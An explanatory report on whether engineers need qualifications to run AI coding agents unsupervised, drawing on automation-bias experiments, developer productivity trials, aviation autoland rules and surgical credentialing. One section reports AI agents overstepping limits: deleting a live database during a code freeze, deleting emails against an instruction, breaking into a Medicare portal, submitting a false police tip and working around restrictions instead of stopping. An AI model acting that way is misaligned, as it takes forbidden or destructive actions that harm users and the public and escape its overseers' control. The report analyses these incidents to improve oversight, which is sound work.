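Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% of the time in the other. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

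These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation lowered doctors' reasoning scores, because only half the cases in the flawed group contained an error. If the entire drop came from those cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower.

So a 20-hour course was not enough to protect doctors from bad advice, even when they were free to ignore it. This trial can't show whether the course helped at all, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, also recruited only people with AI training. To measure how much a course helps, researchers would need to randomly assign people to take it or not, then give both groups the same faulty advice.

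*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they also receive training in AI. But they could benefit more without getting better at catching the models' mistakes. If a tool is usually right, a course that simply taught people to trust it more would raise their average score, but they would do worse whenever the tool was wrong.

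*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly increased the chance of a correct decision, while incorrect support pushed accuracy below the level people reached without AI. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often, which fits the mammography results.

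The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This may be the most useful finding for anyone designing a course for engineers. Telling engineers to be sceptical does little to help them review four thousand changed lines. It helps more to teach them quick checks, such as comparing row counts before and after a database job or listing every file the agent deleted. Reading the agent's own explanation is a weaker check, because the review found that explanations from AI systems do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

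### Experienced developers

The best-known experiment on experienced programmers measured their speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They collected 246 real tasks from those projects and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with the Claude models of early 2025.

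Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

These developers had a great deal of subject expertise and system knowledge. They slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, and they reported that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects. Tool expertise made little visible difference. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to be confident about comparisons within the sample.

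The experiment doesn't show that people who know a system well are bad at supervising AI on it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to its code. They may have been supervising carefully, which takes time. But the researchers didn't check whether the rejected suggestions were worse than the accepted ones, so the experiment offers no direct evidence about how well the developers caught errors.

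The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is more informative. They were experts who had just done work on their own projects, yet they were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower. They might be equally wrong about how many of its mistakes they caught, particularly since people get no immediate sign that they have missed one. A company should therefore be wary of deciding who may use high-autonomy modes by asking engineers whether they feel ready.

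AI tools have improved greatly since then, and the slowdown may well have disappeared. In February, METR (2026) reported a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had returned from the original study took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

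METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers had trouble reporting how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent ran, a difficulty that will grow as people run more agents overnight.

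The gap between 18% and 4% doesn't show that veterans of the first study had learned to use AI better. The intervals overlap too much, and the newcomers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time. Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they could not say by how much. Deciding what to hand over is a large part of supervising an agent that will run alone for hours, so this ability might be worth testing.

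Self-reports still need to be treated with caution. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects its staff had the earlier experiment in mind. If so, people give lower estimates of AI's benefits once they know how badly others have misjudged them.

### Skill that fades with use

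A qualification shows what someone could do on the day of the test. If using agents weakens the skill, or prevents people from acquiring it, the qualifications of people permitted to use a high-autonomy mode will go out of date fastest.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the second possibility in an experiment from Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including a complete solution. All then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

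The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. (The paper gives this as 17%, but 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) They were not significantly faster either. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails). Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

Experience did not prevent the loss. More than half the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the AI group did worse at every level of experience. This matters especially for system knowledge, because even an excellent programmer can learn very little about a new part of the company's software if an agent writes it.

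How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The four participants who left all the coding to the AI finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39%. Seven asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. Four kept asking the AI to check and fix their code, and they were the slowest and scored the lowest, at 24%.

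These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious participants may simply have learned more. If the pattern is real, an engineer who delegates a job overnight and then spends an hour asking the agent about its changes might keep up with the code quite well, while one who only checks that the tests pass would not. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents than with the chat assistant they used, because users don't have to think as much with agents, but they didn't test this.

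In their first pilot study, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter instructions, about a quarter still did. Companies that examine people remotely could have the same problem. For example, an unsupervised online test of whether an engineer can debug code may measure the AI's ability rather than the engineer's.

The Trio experiment lasted about an hour and involved a skill that people didn't yet have. Evidence about losing an established skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious spots. In 2025 they reported that, in colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before the system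 was introduced.

The study compared two periods and was not a randomised experiment, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could account for some of the difference. It also measured how well doctors work without AI, rather than how well they notice when the AI has missed something. Those two abilities are probably related, because a doctor who has come to rely on the highlighted spots will be less likely to find an adenoma the system didn't highlight.

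Regular use of an agent could both help and hurt an engineer's ability to supervise it. Someone who runs an agent every night learns how it tends to fail but gets less practice debugging by hand. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. A company that grants permission based on subject expertise should at least retest that expertise in people who now delegate most of their programming.

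### The expertise that nobody has tested

The experiments differ in the kind of expertise they could say anything about, and in whether they measured supervision at all.

| Study | Expertise it compared or provided | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Subject: three levels of experience in radiology | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| Chest X-ray experiment | Subject: years, specialty and measured skill. Tool: any earlier use of AI | Change in accuracy with AI |
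| Qazi and colleagues | Tool: everyone took the same 20-hour course | Accuracy with flawed advice |
| Becker and colleagues | System: familiarity with each task. Tool: earlier use of Cursor | Time taken |
| Shen and Tamkin | Subject: years of programming | Knowledge of a new library |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Subject: all were experienced endoscopists | Detection without AI, before and after its introduction |

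Only Dratsch and colleagues compared how well people with more and less subject expertise resist wrong output. No study has made that comparison for knowledge of the system. Becker and colleagues come closest, but they measured time rather than resistance to wrong output.

People who don't know the system can't spot some of the worst mistakes that agents make. When an agent proposes to delete a job on a shared cluster, the command may be well formed, and even a brilliant programmer can't tell that it's wrong without knowing whose job it is. A mediocre programmer who sits next to the job's owner would spot the problem at once.

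The experiments also gave people one decision at a time, with advice to accept or reject. An engineer using a high-autonomy mode makes most decisions before the agent starts, by writing the instructions and choosing what it can access, and the rest in the morning, when the damage may already have happened. Because the classifier can wrongly treat a vague instruction as consent, writing a precise request may be as important as catching errors afterwards. Writing one draws on all three kinds of expertise, since the engineer has to know what could go wrong with a force push, how the agent interprets "clean up", and which branches other people are using.

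A company could fill part of this gap by asking two groups of equally senior engineers, one familiar with a codebase and one not, to review the same overnight run with several seeded errors. If familiarity made as much difference as experience did for the radiologists, with one group catching about 20% of the errors and the other about 45%, around fifty judgements per group would normally be enough to show it. Ten engineers per group could review five errors each, though the company might need a few more engineers because some people are consistently better than others. If the two groups did equally well, the company would have no reason to require familiarity with the codebase for running agents on it.

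## What usage records and accidents show about who was in charge

Until somebody runs that experiment, a company deciding whether to require expertise has to rely on weaker evidence. Agent developers keep records of how new and experienced users work with their products, and reports of a few accidents describe who started the agent and what it had permission to do.

### From approving to monitoring

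The best-known usage figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent never waits for permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic had not yet released auto mode, so no classifier was checking these commands in the user's place.

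Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic explains both trends by saying that newcomers who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, whereas veterans let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, veterans have moved from approving each step, which Anthropic's testers did badly, to a kind of supervision that people may do better. Anthropic concludes that rules should not require a person to approve every action, and should focus instead on whether someone is in a position to intervene. A company that accepts this has some reason to give experienced users more freedom.

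But other things could produce the same figures. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. Claude Code also started in Manual mode by default at the time, so anyone who had never looked at the settings counted as a careful approver.

The veterans are also unusually heavy users. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the report came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who use the agent that much may have been happy to leave it alone from the start. Following the same users from their first session would show how much individuals change.

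Suppose people interrupt at one rate when they approve each action and at another when they don't, regardless of experience, and that both kinds of session have about the same number of turns. As auto-approved sessions grew from 20% to 40% of the total, the average interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9% only if people interrupted 21% of turns in those sessions and 1% in the others. A gap that large would be good evidence that people actively monitor auto-approved sessions. If the real gap is smaller, harder tasks or different users must explain part of the rise. The report doesn't give separate rates for the two kinds of session.

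Even veterans interrupt only 9% of turns, which is a low rate for something that is supposed to replace review. Many interruptions are not about catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people corrected the agent or supplied missing technical context in 32%. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If veterans interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

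People also seem to be less involved in more complex work. Among developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. This drop may reflect the tasks more than anyone's judgement, because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

None of these figures measures harm, so they can't show whether experienced users' agents delete fewer databases than newcomers' agents do. Anthropic's August comparison of flagged sessions did grade harm, but it grouped the sessions by permission mode, not by the user's experience. Monitoring also requires someone to be present, so an engineer who starts a job and goes to bed won't interrupt any turns, however experienced they are.

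### Who gets the job done

Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring results. A model read about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and rated how expert each user seemed at the task. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

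The model also classified whether each session succeeded. The strictest measure, verified success, required at least one piece of solid evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. The comparisons adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value and subject, the month, and whether the user worked in software.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
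|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, whereas in the mammography experiment most of it came at the top of the range. The two results are compatible, because finishing a task and noticing that a confident suggestion is wrong are different skills. A company that wants agents to produce useful work could require fairly little expertise, while one that worries about rare mistakes might need to require much more.

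Occupation mattered less than knowledge of the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic suspects managers may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for. A rule that reserved a high-autonomy mode for people with "engineer" in their job title would exclude many who do almost as well.

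These ratings are partly circular, because one of the signals of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. The same person may look less expert when a session goes badly, which would exaggerate the link between expertise and success. Anthropic also could not observe what happened after a session, so a session could count as a success even if the agent overwrote a colleague's work along the way. Experts had more scope for that kind of accident, since each of their prompts set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. The study excluded non-interactive sessions, which are probably the closest to an overnight run.

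There is little independent data on how results vary with users' level of experience. Anthropic's February report cites a 2025 paper by Sarkar, who found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. They may have given better instructions and received better code, or they may have checked it less, and the acceptance rate alone doesn't show which.

### Two people whose instructions failed

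Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was not a professional engineer. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts, using an agent from Replit, a platform for making software. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

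Lemkin already had plenty of warning. Tom's Hardware describes him complaining about unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data, but still being in a positive mood at the end of the eighth day. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post in which he wrote that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". So he knew that telling the agent to freeze the code did not work, but it still had access to the live data.

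He then seems to have believed the agent when it told him the deletion was permanent, a mistake that some training might have prevented. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Summer Yue was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, so her job was to make AI systems do what people intend. She had used OpenClaw to sort email in a small test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

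The likely cause was context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software replaces the earlier part with a shorter summary. Yue said the agent lost her instruction this way, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). The larger inbox probably filled the available space, which the test inbox had never done. Windows Central quotes a reply in which she said she had deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive.

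Lemkin and Yue both believed they had per-action approval, but they had only asked for it in words. The model could still act without approval, so they were relying on it to comply. Claude Code's Manual mode would still require approval if the model lost the instruction, because the software enforces the requirement.

### Two accidents at AI developers

The organisations with the most expertise in agents have had accidents too. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that OpenAI's research team had assigned the agent to study public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It turned to the Medicare portal after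 failing to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency.

There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's internal program files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by writing to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that in October the company disclosed two more incidents it rated critical, which had also taken months to come out.

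On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then performing them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The agent filled in the page's form and claimed that it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached the police, who learned of it when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October.

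Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) judges that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". In most of them, an agent that could not finish a task worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The Philadelphia tip looks different because performing a task on a page with a tip form could easily mean submitting a tip, so the agent may have been doing more or less what it had been told.

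### Whether a gate would have helped

These judgements about each case rest on public accounts and on hindsight.

| Case | Who set the agent to work | What it could do | Would a qualification have prevented it? | Would sign-off? | Would narrower permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A founder with no engineering background | Change a live database | Possibly | Unlikely | Yes |
| Meta | An AI safety director | Delete email from a main inbox | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
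| Medicare | OpenAI's research team | Reach outside websites without the usual safeguards | Unlikely | Only with a close look at the settings | Yes, if very narrow |
| Philadelphia | Anthropic | Submit forms on live websites | Unlikely | Quite possibly | Yes |

Lemkin's case is the strongest one for requiring a qualification. An introductory course for engineers would cover keeping a test database separate from the live one and checking that a backup works before it is needed. Replit later separated the databases, according to Geeks Around Globe. But Lemkin kept going after the agent had ignored him for days, and it isn't obvious that a certificate would have changed that.

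Yue would have passed almost any test of AI knowledge. She had also done the supervised practice that a sensible qualification would require. The practice gave her false confidence because the inbox she used was too small to trigger the failure. A company that qualifies engineers on a small project could make the same mistake. At least part of the test should be as long and as large as the real job.

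The staff at OpenAI and Anthropic presumably had plenty of expertise with the tools, but they lacked knowledge of the systems their agents would touch. No qualification could give them that knowledge for websites the agent picked for itself or drew at random.

Sign-off would have done little in the two individuals' cases. Lemkin ran the company and would have been approving his own request, and few people would ask a manager before letting software tidy their inbox. At the AI developers, its value would have depended on what the approver reviewed. Somebody who read only the task "Research medical spending" would probably have approved it, because the danger came from combining open internet access with missing safeguards. The Philadelphia task should have worried a careful reader by itself, because nobody could know which forms a random selection of pages would include. Anthropic thinks it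 might have avoided some of its failures if the tasks had specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network access, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Those three items are also a reasonable minimum for a sign-off form.

Narrower permissions do best in every row. Lemkin's agent could have worked on a copy of the database, Yue's could have had the ability to label emails but not delete them, and Anthropic's could have practised on saved copies of webpages. The Medicare case is harder because the portal was a public website and the agent got in through its public page, so limiting the agent to public websites would not have stopped it. OpenAI would have needed to give it downloaded data or a short list of approved sites, which would have made it much worse at research. Anthropic accepted a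 similar trade-off in October, when it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

This option looks better in hindsight, though, because after an accident everyone knows which permission to remove. Beforehand, a company has to guess, and each permission it removes makes some legitimate job harder. Somebody also has to know the system well enough to choose the right ones. A qualification may be most useful if it tests whether an engineer can cut a list of everything the agent could reach down to what a given job needs.

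### Why accidents cannot give a rate

Three of these four accidents involved AI specialists. Nobody has counted the sessions without accidents, so these four cases do not establish that specialists are more dangerous or that expertise makes no difference.

Suppose the four cases were a fair sample of all accidents, so that specialists had 75% of them. If specialists ran 90% of high-autonomy sessions, everyone else would be three times as likely as specialists to have an accident in any given session. If specialists ran only half the sessions, they would be three times as likely as everyone else to have one. The same four cases could therefore support opposite rules, depending on the share of sessions that specialists ran, which no case report includes.

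The cases are not a fair sample either. Yue's lost email became news because of her job, while an accountant who lost 200 emails the same way would probably have told a few colleagues. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it could search billions of runs, which most companies can't do. In Coker's report, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, a security firm, said that if one of the best-resourced laboratories can't see what its own agent is doing, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. Accidents at companies that keep poor records are mostly missing from the comparison. Records of well-publicised cases can also be vague about the damage. The AI Incident Database, for example, records only that Yue's agent attempted to delete emails.

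Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives one of the rare counts that include uneventful runs. It describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, most of them from testing and training, for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search found four, or about one per 120 million transcripts. An earlier search covered only cybersecurity tests in which the company believed the model could have reached the internet. It found three cases in about 141,000 transcripts, or one per 47,000, a rate about 2,500 times as high. All four incidents happened in tests by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet. The lower rate therefore mostly reflects how many transcripts came from settings where such an accident was unlikely or impossible.

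Serious accidents are too rare for most companies to learn much from their own, but blocked commands are common. At Gusto, the classifier denied at least one action in about 10% of sessions after mid-May, according to Anthropic. A company could compare that rate between people who know a codebase and people who don't. About 1,500 sessions from each group would usually be enough to distinguish a 10% rate from a 7% rate, if a few heavy users don't dominate either group. Some denials are false alarms, and harder jobs will produce more denials, so the comparison should cover similar work.

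## Setting a qualification: lessons from aviation and medicine

A company that wants only qualified engineers to run agents overnight has to decide what to test, how to test it and how long a pass stays valid. Airlines and hospitals have long faced the same decisions. In medicine, researchers have also checked whether people who do well on the tests get better results in their work.

### Landing in fog

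Many airliners can land automatically. The pilots select the system, monitor it and take over if it fails, so automatic landing in fog is probably aviation's closest match to a high-autonomy mode. The main difference is that the pilots stay alert at the controls, while someone who turns on a high-autonomy AI mode may be asleep or away.

The US rules sort these landings by how low the aircraft may descend before the pilots must see the runway, and by how far they can see along it. In Category I, the easiest, they must see the runway by 200 feet above the ground. In Category III, they may descend below 100 feet before seeing it, or touch down without seeing it at all. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO) for Takeoff, Landing* (2018) allows US airlines to land with visibility as low as 300 feet. At 140 knots, a typical landing speed, an aircraft covers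 that distance in about 1.3 seconds.

The FAA compares approval for Category III landings to a stool with three legs: the aircraft's landing system, the crew's qualification and the equipment serving the runway. The most restrictive of the three sets the limit. If a crew qualified to land with 300 feet of visibility flies an aircraft limited to 600, they may land only when visibility is at least 600 feet.

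The airline also needs its own authorisation. A sample in the FAA's *OpSpec/MSpec/LOA C060, Category II and Category III Instrument Approach and Landing Operations* (2017) lists each aircraft model with its lowest permitted visibility, any restricted runways, and when the crew must abandon the landing. It covers only pilots who have completed the airline's approved training and passed a check by an FAA inspector or one of the airline's own check pilots. A company could write its overnight permission in a similar form, naming the agent and mode, the systems it may access, the qualified engineers, and the events that must stop a run. An engineer qualified for the payroll system would still need an agent that the company had cleared for that system.

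Pilots start with ground training on runway lighting, visibility reports, wind limits and the signs of each kind of failure. They then use a simulator to practise landing in the worst visibility they will be allowed, abandoning landings, and dealing with failures in the aircraft and on the ground. If an airline uses different equipment for different categories, it has to train pilots on each combination.

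The Category III check for automatic systems is short. It requires at least one automatic landing to a full stop and one landing abandoned close to the ground. At later checks, pilots who have recently made an automatic landing can skip that part, but they must still perform the abandoned landing. Recurrent training also spends little time on normal automatic landings, because crews do those anyway, and concentrates on failures they rarely see. A test for engineers should also concentrate on rare failures rather than routine operation.

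After simulator training, a captain who will fly by hand using a head-up display, which projects guidance in front of the windscreen, needs at least ten landings in ordinary service. For an automatic landing system, the FAA recommends only one, and a good enough simulator can replace it. The FAA can ask for so little because engineers have separately shown that dangerous failures of the landing system are "extremely improbable", which it defines as about one in a billion per landing or less. No developer has a comparable figure for an agent, so companies shouldn't use the one-landing recommendation as a model.

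Pilots must also requalify before relying on the landing system in poor weather if they have not used it within a period that other regulations define. Options include a simulator session, a new check or a flight with a check pilot.

Before the FAA authorises an airline, the airline has to show that its training, maintenance and procedures work together. An airline with only Category I experience must make 100 landings with the new system in Category I weather or better. At least 90% must succeed, and an FAA inspector should watch at least 10 of the 100. For the next six months, the airline can land only when visibility is at least 1,200 feet. The minimum is then 700 or 600 feet for another six months, before it can drop to 400 or 300. An airline that already flies Category II and wants to use the same aircraft for Category III needs only 25 landings and shorter trial periods.

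For at least the first year after authorisation, the airline sends the FAA a monthly summary. It counts the satisfactory approaches and explains each unsatisfactory one, separating faults in the aircraft from problems on the ground or instructions from air traffic control. If a failure forces the crew to intervene below 100 feet in bad weather, the airline should report it as soon as possible.

Ninety successes in 100 landings are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The demonstration can reveal poor maintenance or confusing procedures, but it has almost no chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a million landings. A company that completed 100 overnight runs without an accident could rule out an accident rate much above 3%, but not a rate of 1%, which would be terrible for a payroll system.

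Some of these approvals require automation rather than just allowing it. For a Category II landing with a visibility of 1,000 feet, the FAA requires even excellent pilots to use either automatic landing or a head-up display certified for Category III, all the way to touchdown. A company could similarly require the classifier in auto mode for ordinary work, and let people work without it only if they have a special qualification.

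### Licences, certificates and privileges

An American surgeon usually has three kinds of permission. A state licence makes it legal to practise medicine, and the same licence covers a dermatologist and a heart surgeon. Board certification shows that the doctor has met a specialty's standards, usually including an exam. Certification is legally voluntary, but many hospitals require it. A privilege is a hospital's permission for a specific clinician to perform a specific procedure there.

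Permission to run an agent on a particular company's live systems is most like a privilege, because only the employer can check whether an engineer knows those systems.

Hospitals expect surgeons to be competent at an operation before they do it with a robot, which the surgeon controls from a console. *What credentials are required for robotic‐assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* lists the usual conditions. Surgeons need an unrestricted licence, current membership of a board or college, and an existing privilege to do the operation without the robot. They must also have done at least 20 relevant open or keyhole operations in the past 12 months with acceptable results. A course on AI agents, by contrast, might well accept people who could not do the agent's work themselves.

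Surgeons next operate while an experienced colleague, called a proctor, watches. According to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, the Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons recommends at least three to five proctored operations before a surgeon operates independently, then 20 to 24 robotic procedures a year to keep the permission. *Implementation of robotic surgery in Dubai* describes a hospital that borrowed its criteria from one in New York and requires existing privileges, online modules, simulator training and a hands-on course as well as proctoring.

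No universal standard requires hospitals to do any of this. The manufacturer of the best-known surgical robot trains surgeons, but it has no legal authority to make them qualify before it sells the machine to a hospital. Patients' lawyers have successfully argued that a hospital is liable if it lets surgeons use the robot without checking their competence. AI developers are in much the same position as the manufacturer.

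Case counts are popular because they are easy to check. *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) notes that many hospitals use the number of supervised cases as a stand-in for proficiency. But surgeons learn at very different speeds. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* cites an expert consensus that earlier experience with keyhole surgery, simulation and structured supervision can shorten the learning curve for some procedures from over 150 cases to as few as 12 to 15. Any single threshold in that range would pass some surgeons too early and hold others back for months. Counting an engineer's agent sessions would have the same problem, and the count would be easier to inflate, because anyone can start a hundred trivial sessions.

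### Whether credentials predict results

The European guideline found no data linking credentialing for robotic surgery to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes. There is much better evidence about measured skill.

In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) studied 20 surgeons in Michigan who performed keyhole gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. Each surgeon submitted one video of their own operating. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The researchers compared the ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients in a registry, adjusting for each patient's risk.

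| Outcome | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Repeat operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

These differences are large for a test that used one video per surgeon, especially since the surgeons chose their own videos and presumably avoided their worst work. But each quarter contained only five surgeons, and nobody assigned patients to them at random.

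A published letter, also titled *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), objected that the finding might not hold for other kinds of surgery. A later study supported the objection. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) took 20 surgeons whose peers had rated their gastric bypasses and examined their results in sleeve gastrectomy, another keyhole operation on the stomach. The complication rate was 5.7% for the top-rated surgeons and 5.5% for the bottom-rated. If skill ratings don't carry over between two weight-loss operations, a company should be careful about letting an engineer who qualified to run agents on a website run them on a database.

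Within a single procedure, the link between surgeons' technical skill and patients' outcomes looks fairly reliable. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023) found 12 studies that compared video scores with patients' outcomes, and 11 of them reported that better scores went with better outcomes. The link may be weaker than this count suggests, since journals tend to prefer positive results.

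Skill can also look harmful when the best people get the hardest work. Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024), in *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, rated the skill of ten surgeons who removed kidney tumours with a robot. Each extra point of skill was associated with an 8.2-point drop in the percentage of patients with cancer at the edge of the removed tissue, but also with a 9.4-point rise in the percentage whose kidney went without blood for over 30 minutes. The researchers suspect that skilled surgeons get more difficult cases. A company that compares incidents between qualified and unqualified engineers will have to allow for differences in the difficulty of their work, or it may wrongly conclude that its qualification causes accidents.

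Written exam scores also seem to predict patient outcomes. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) compared new hospital doctors' certification exam scores with the ratings they received at the end of their training. The data covered nearly 7,000 doctors and half a million hospital stays, according to *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), a press release from the American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs the exam. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter (interval 3.1% to 13%), as AAHPM's *In Other News* reports. The end-of-training ratings showed no link with outcomes.

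The same board found a similar difference in seven-day deaths for an assessment that doctors take throughout their careers, according to the ACEHP Almanac. The board has an interest in showing that its exams matter, and it employs the lead researcher. Still, the comparison counts against letting a manager decide who is ready. Training programme staff, who knew the doctors, gave the ratings that failed to predict outcomes, whereas strangers rated the surgeons by watching a video. Perhaps people judge work more accurately when they don't know whose it is.

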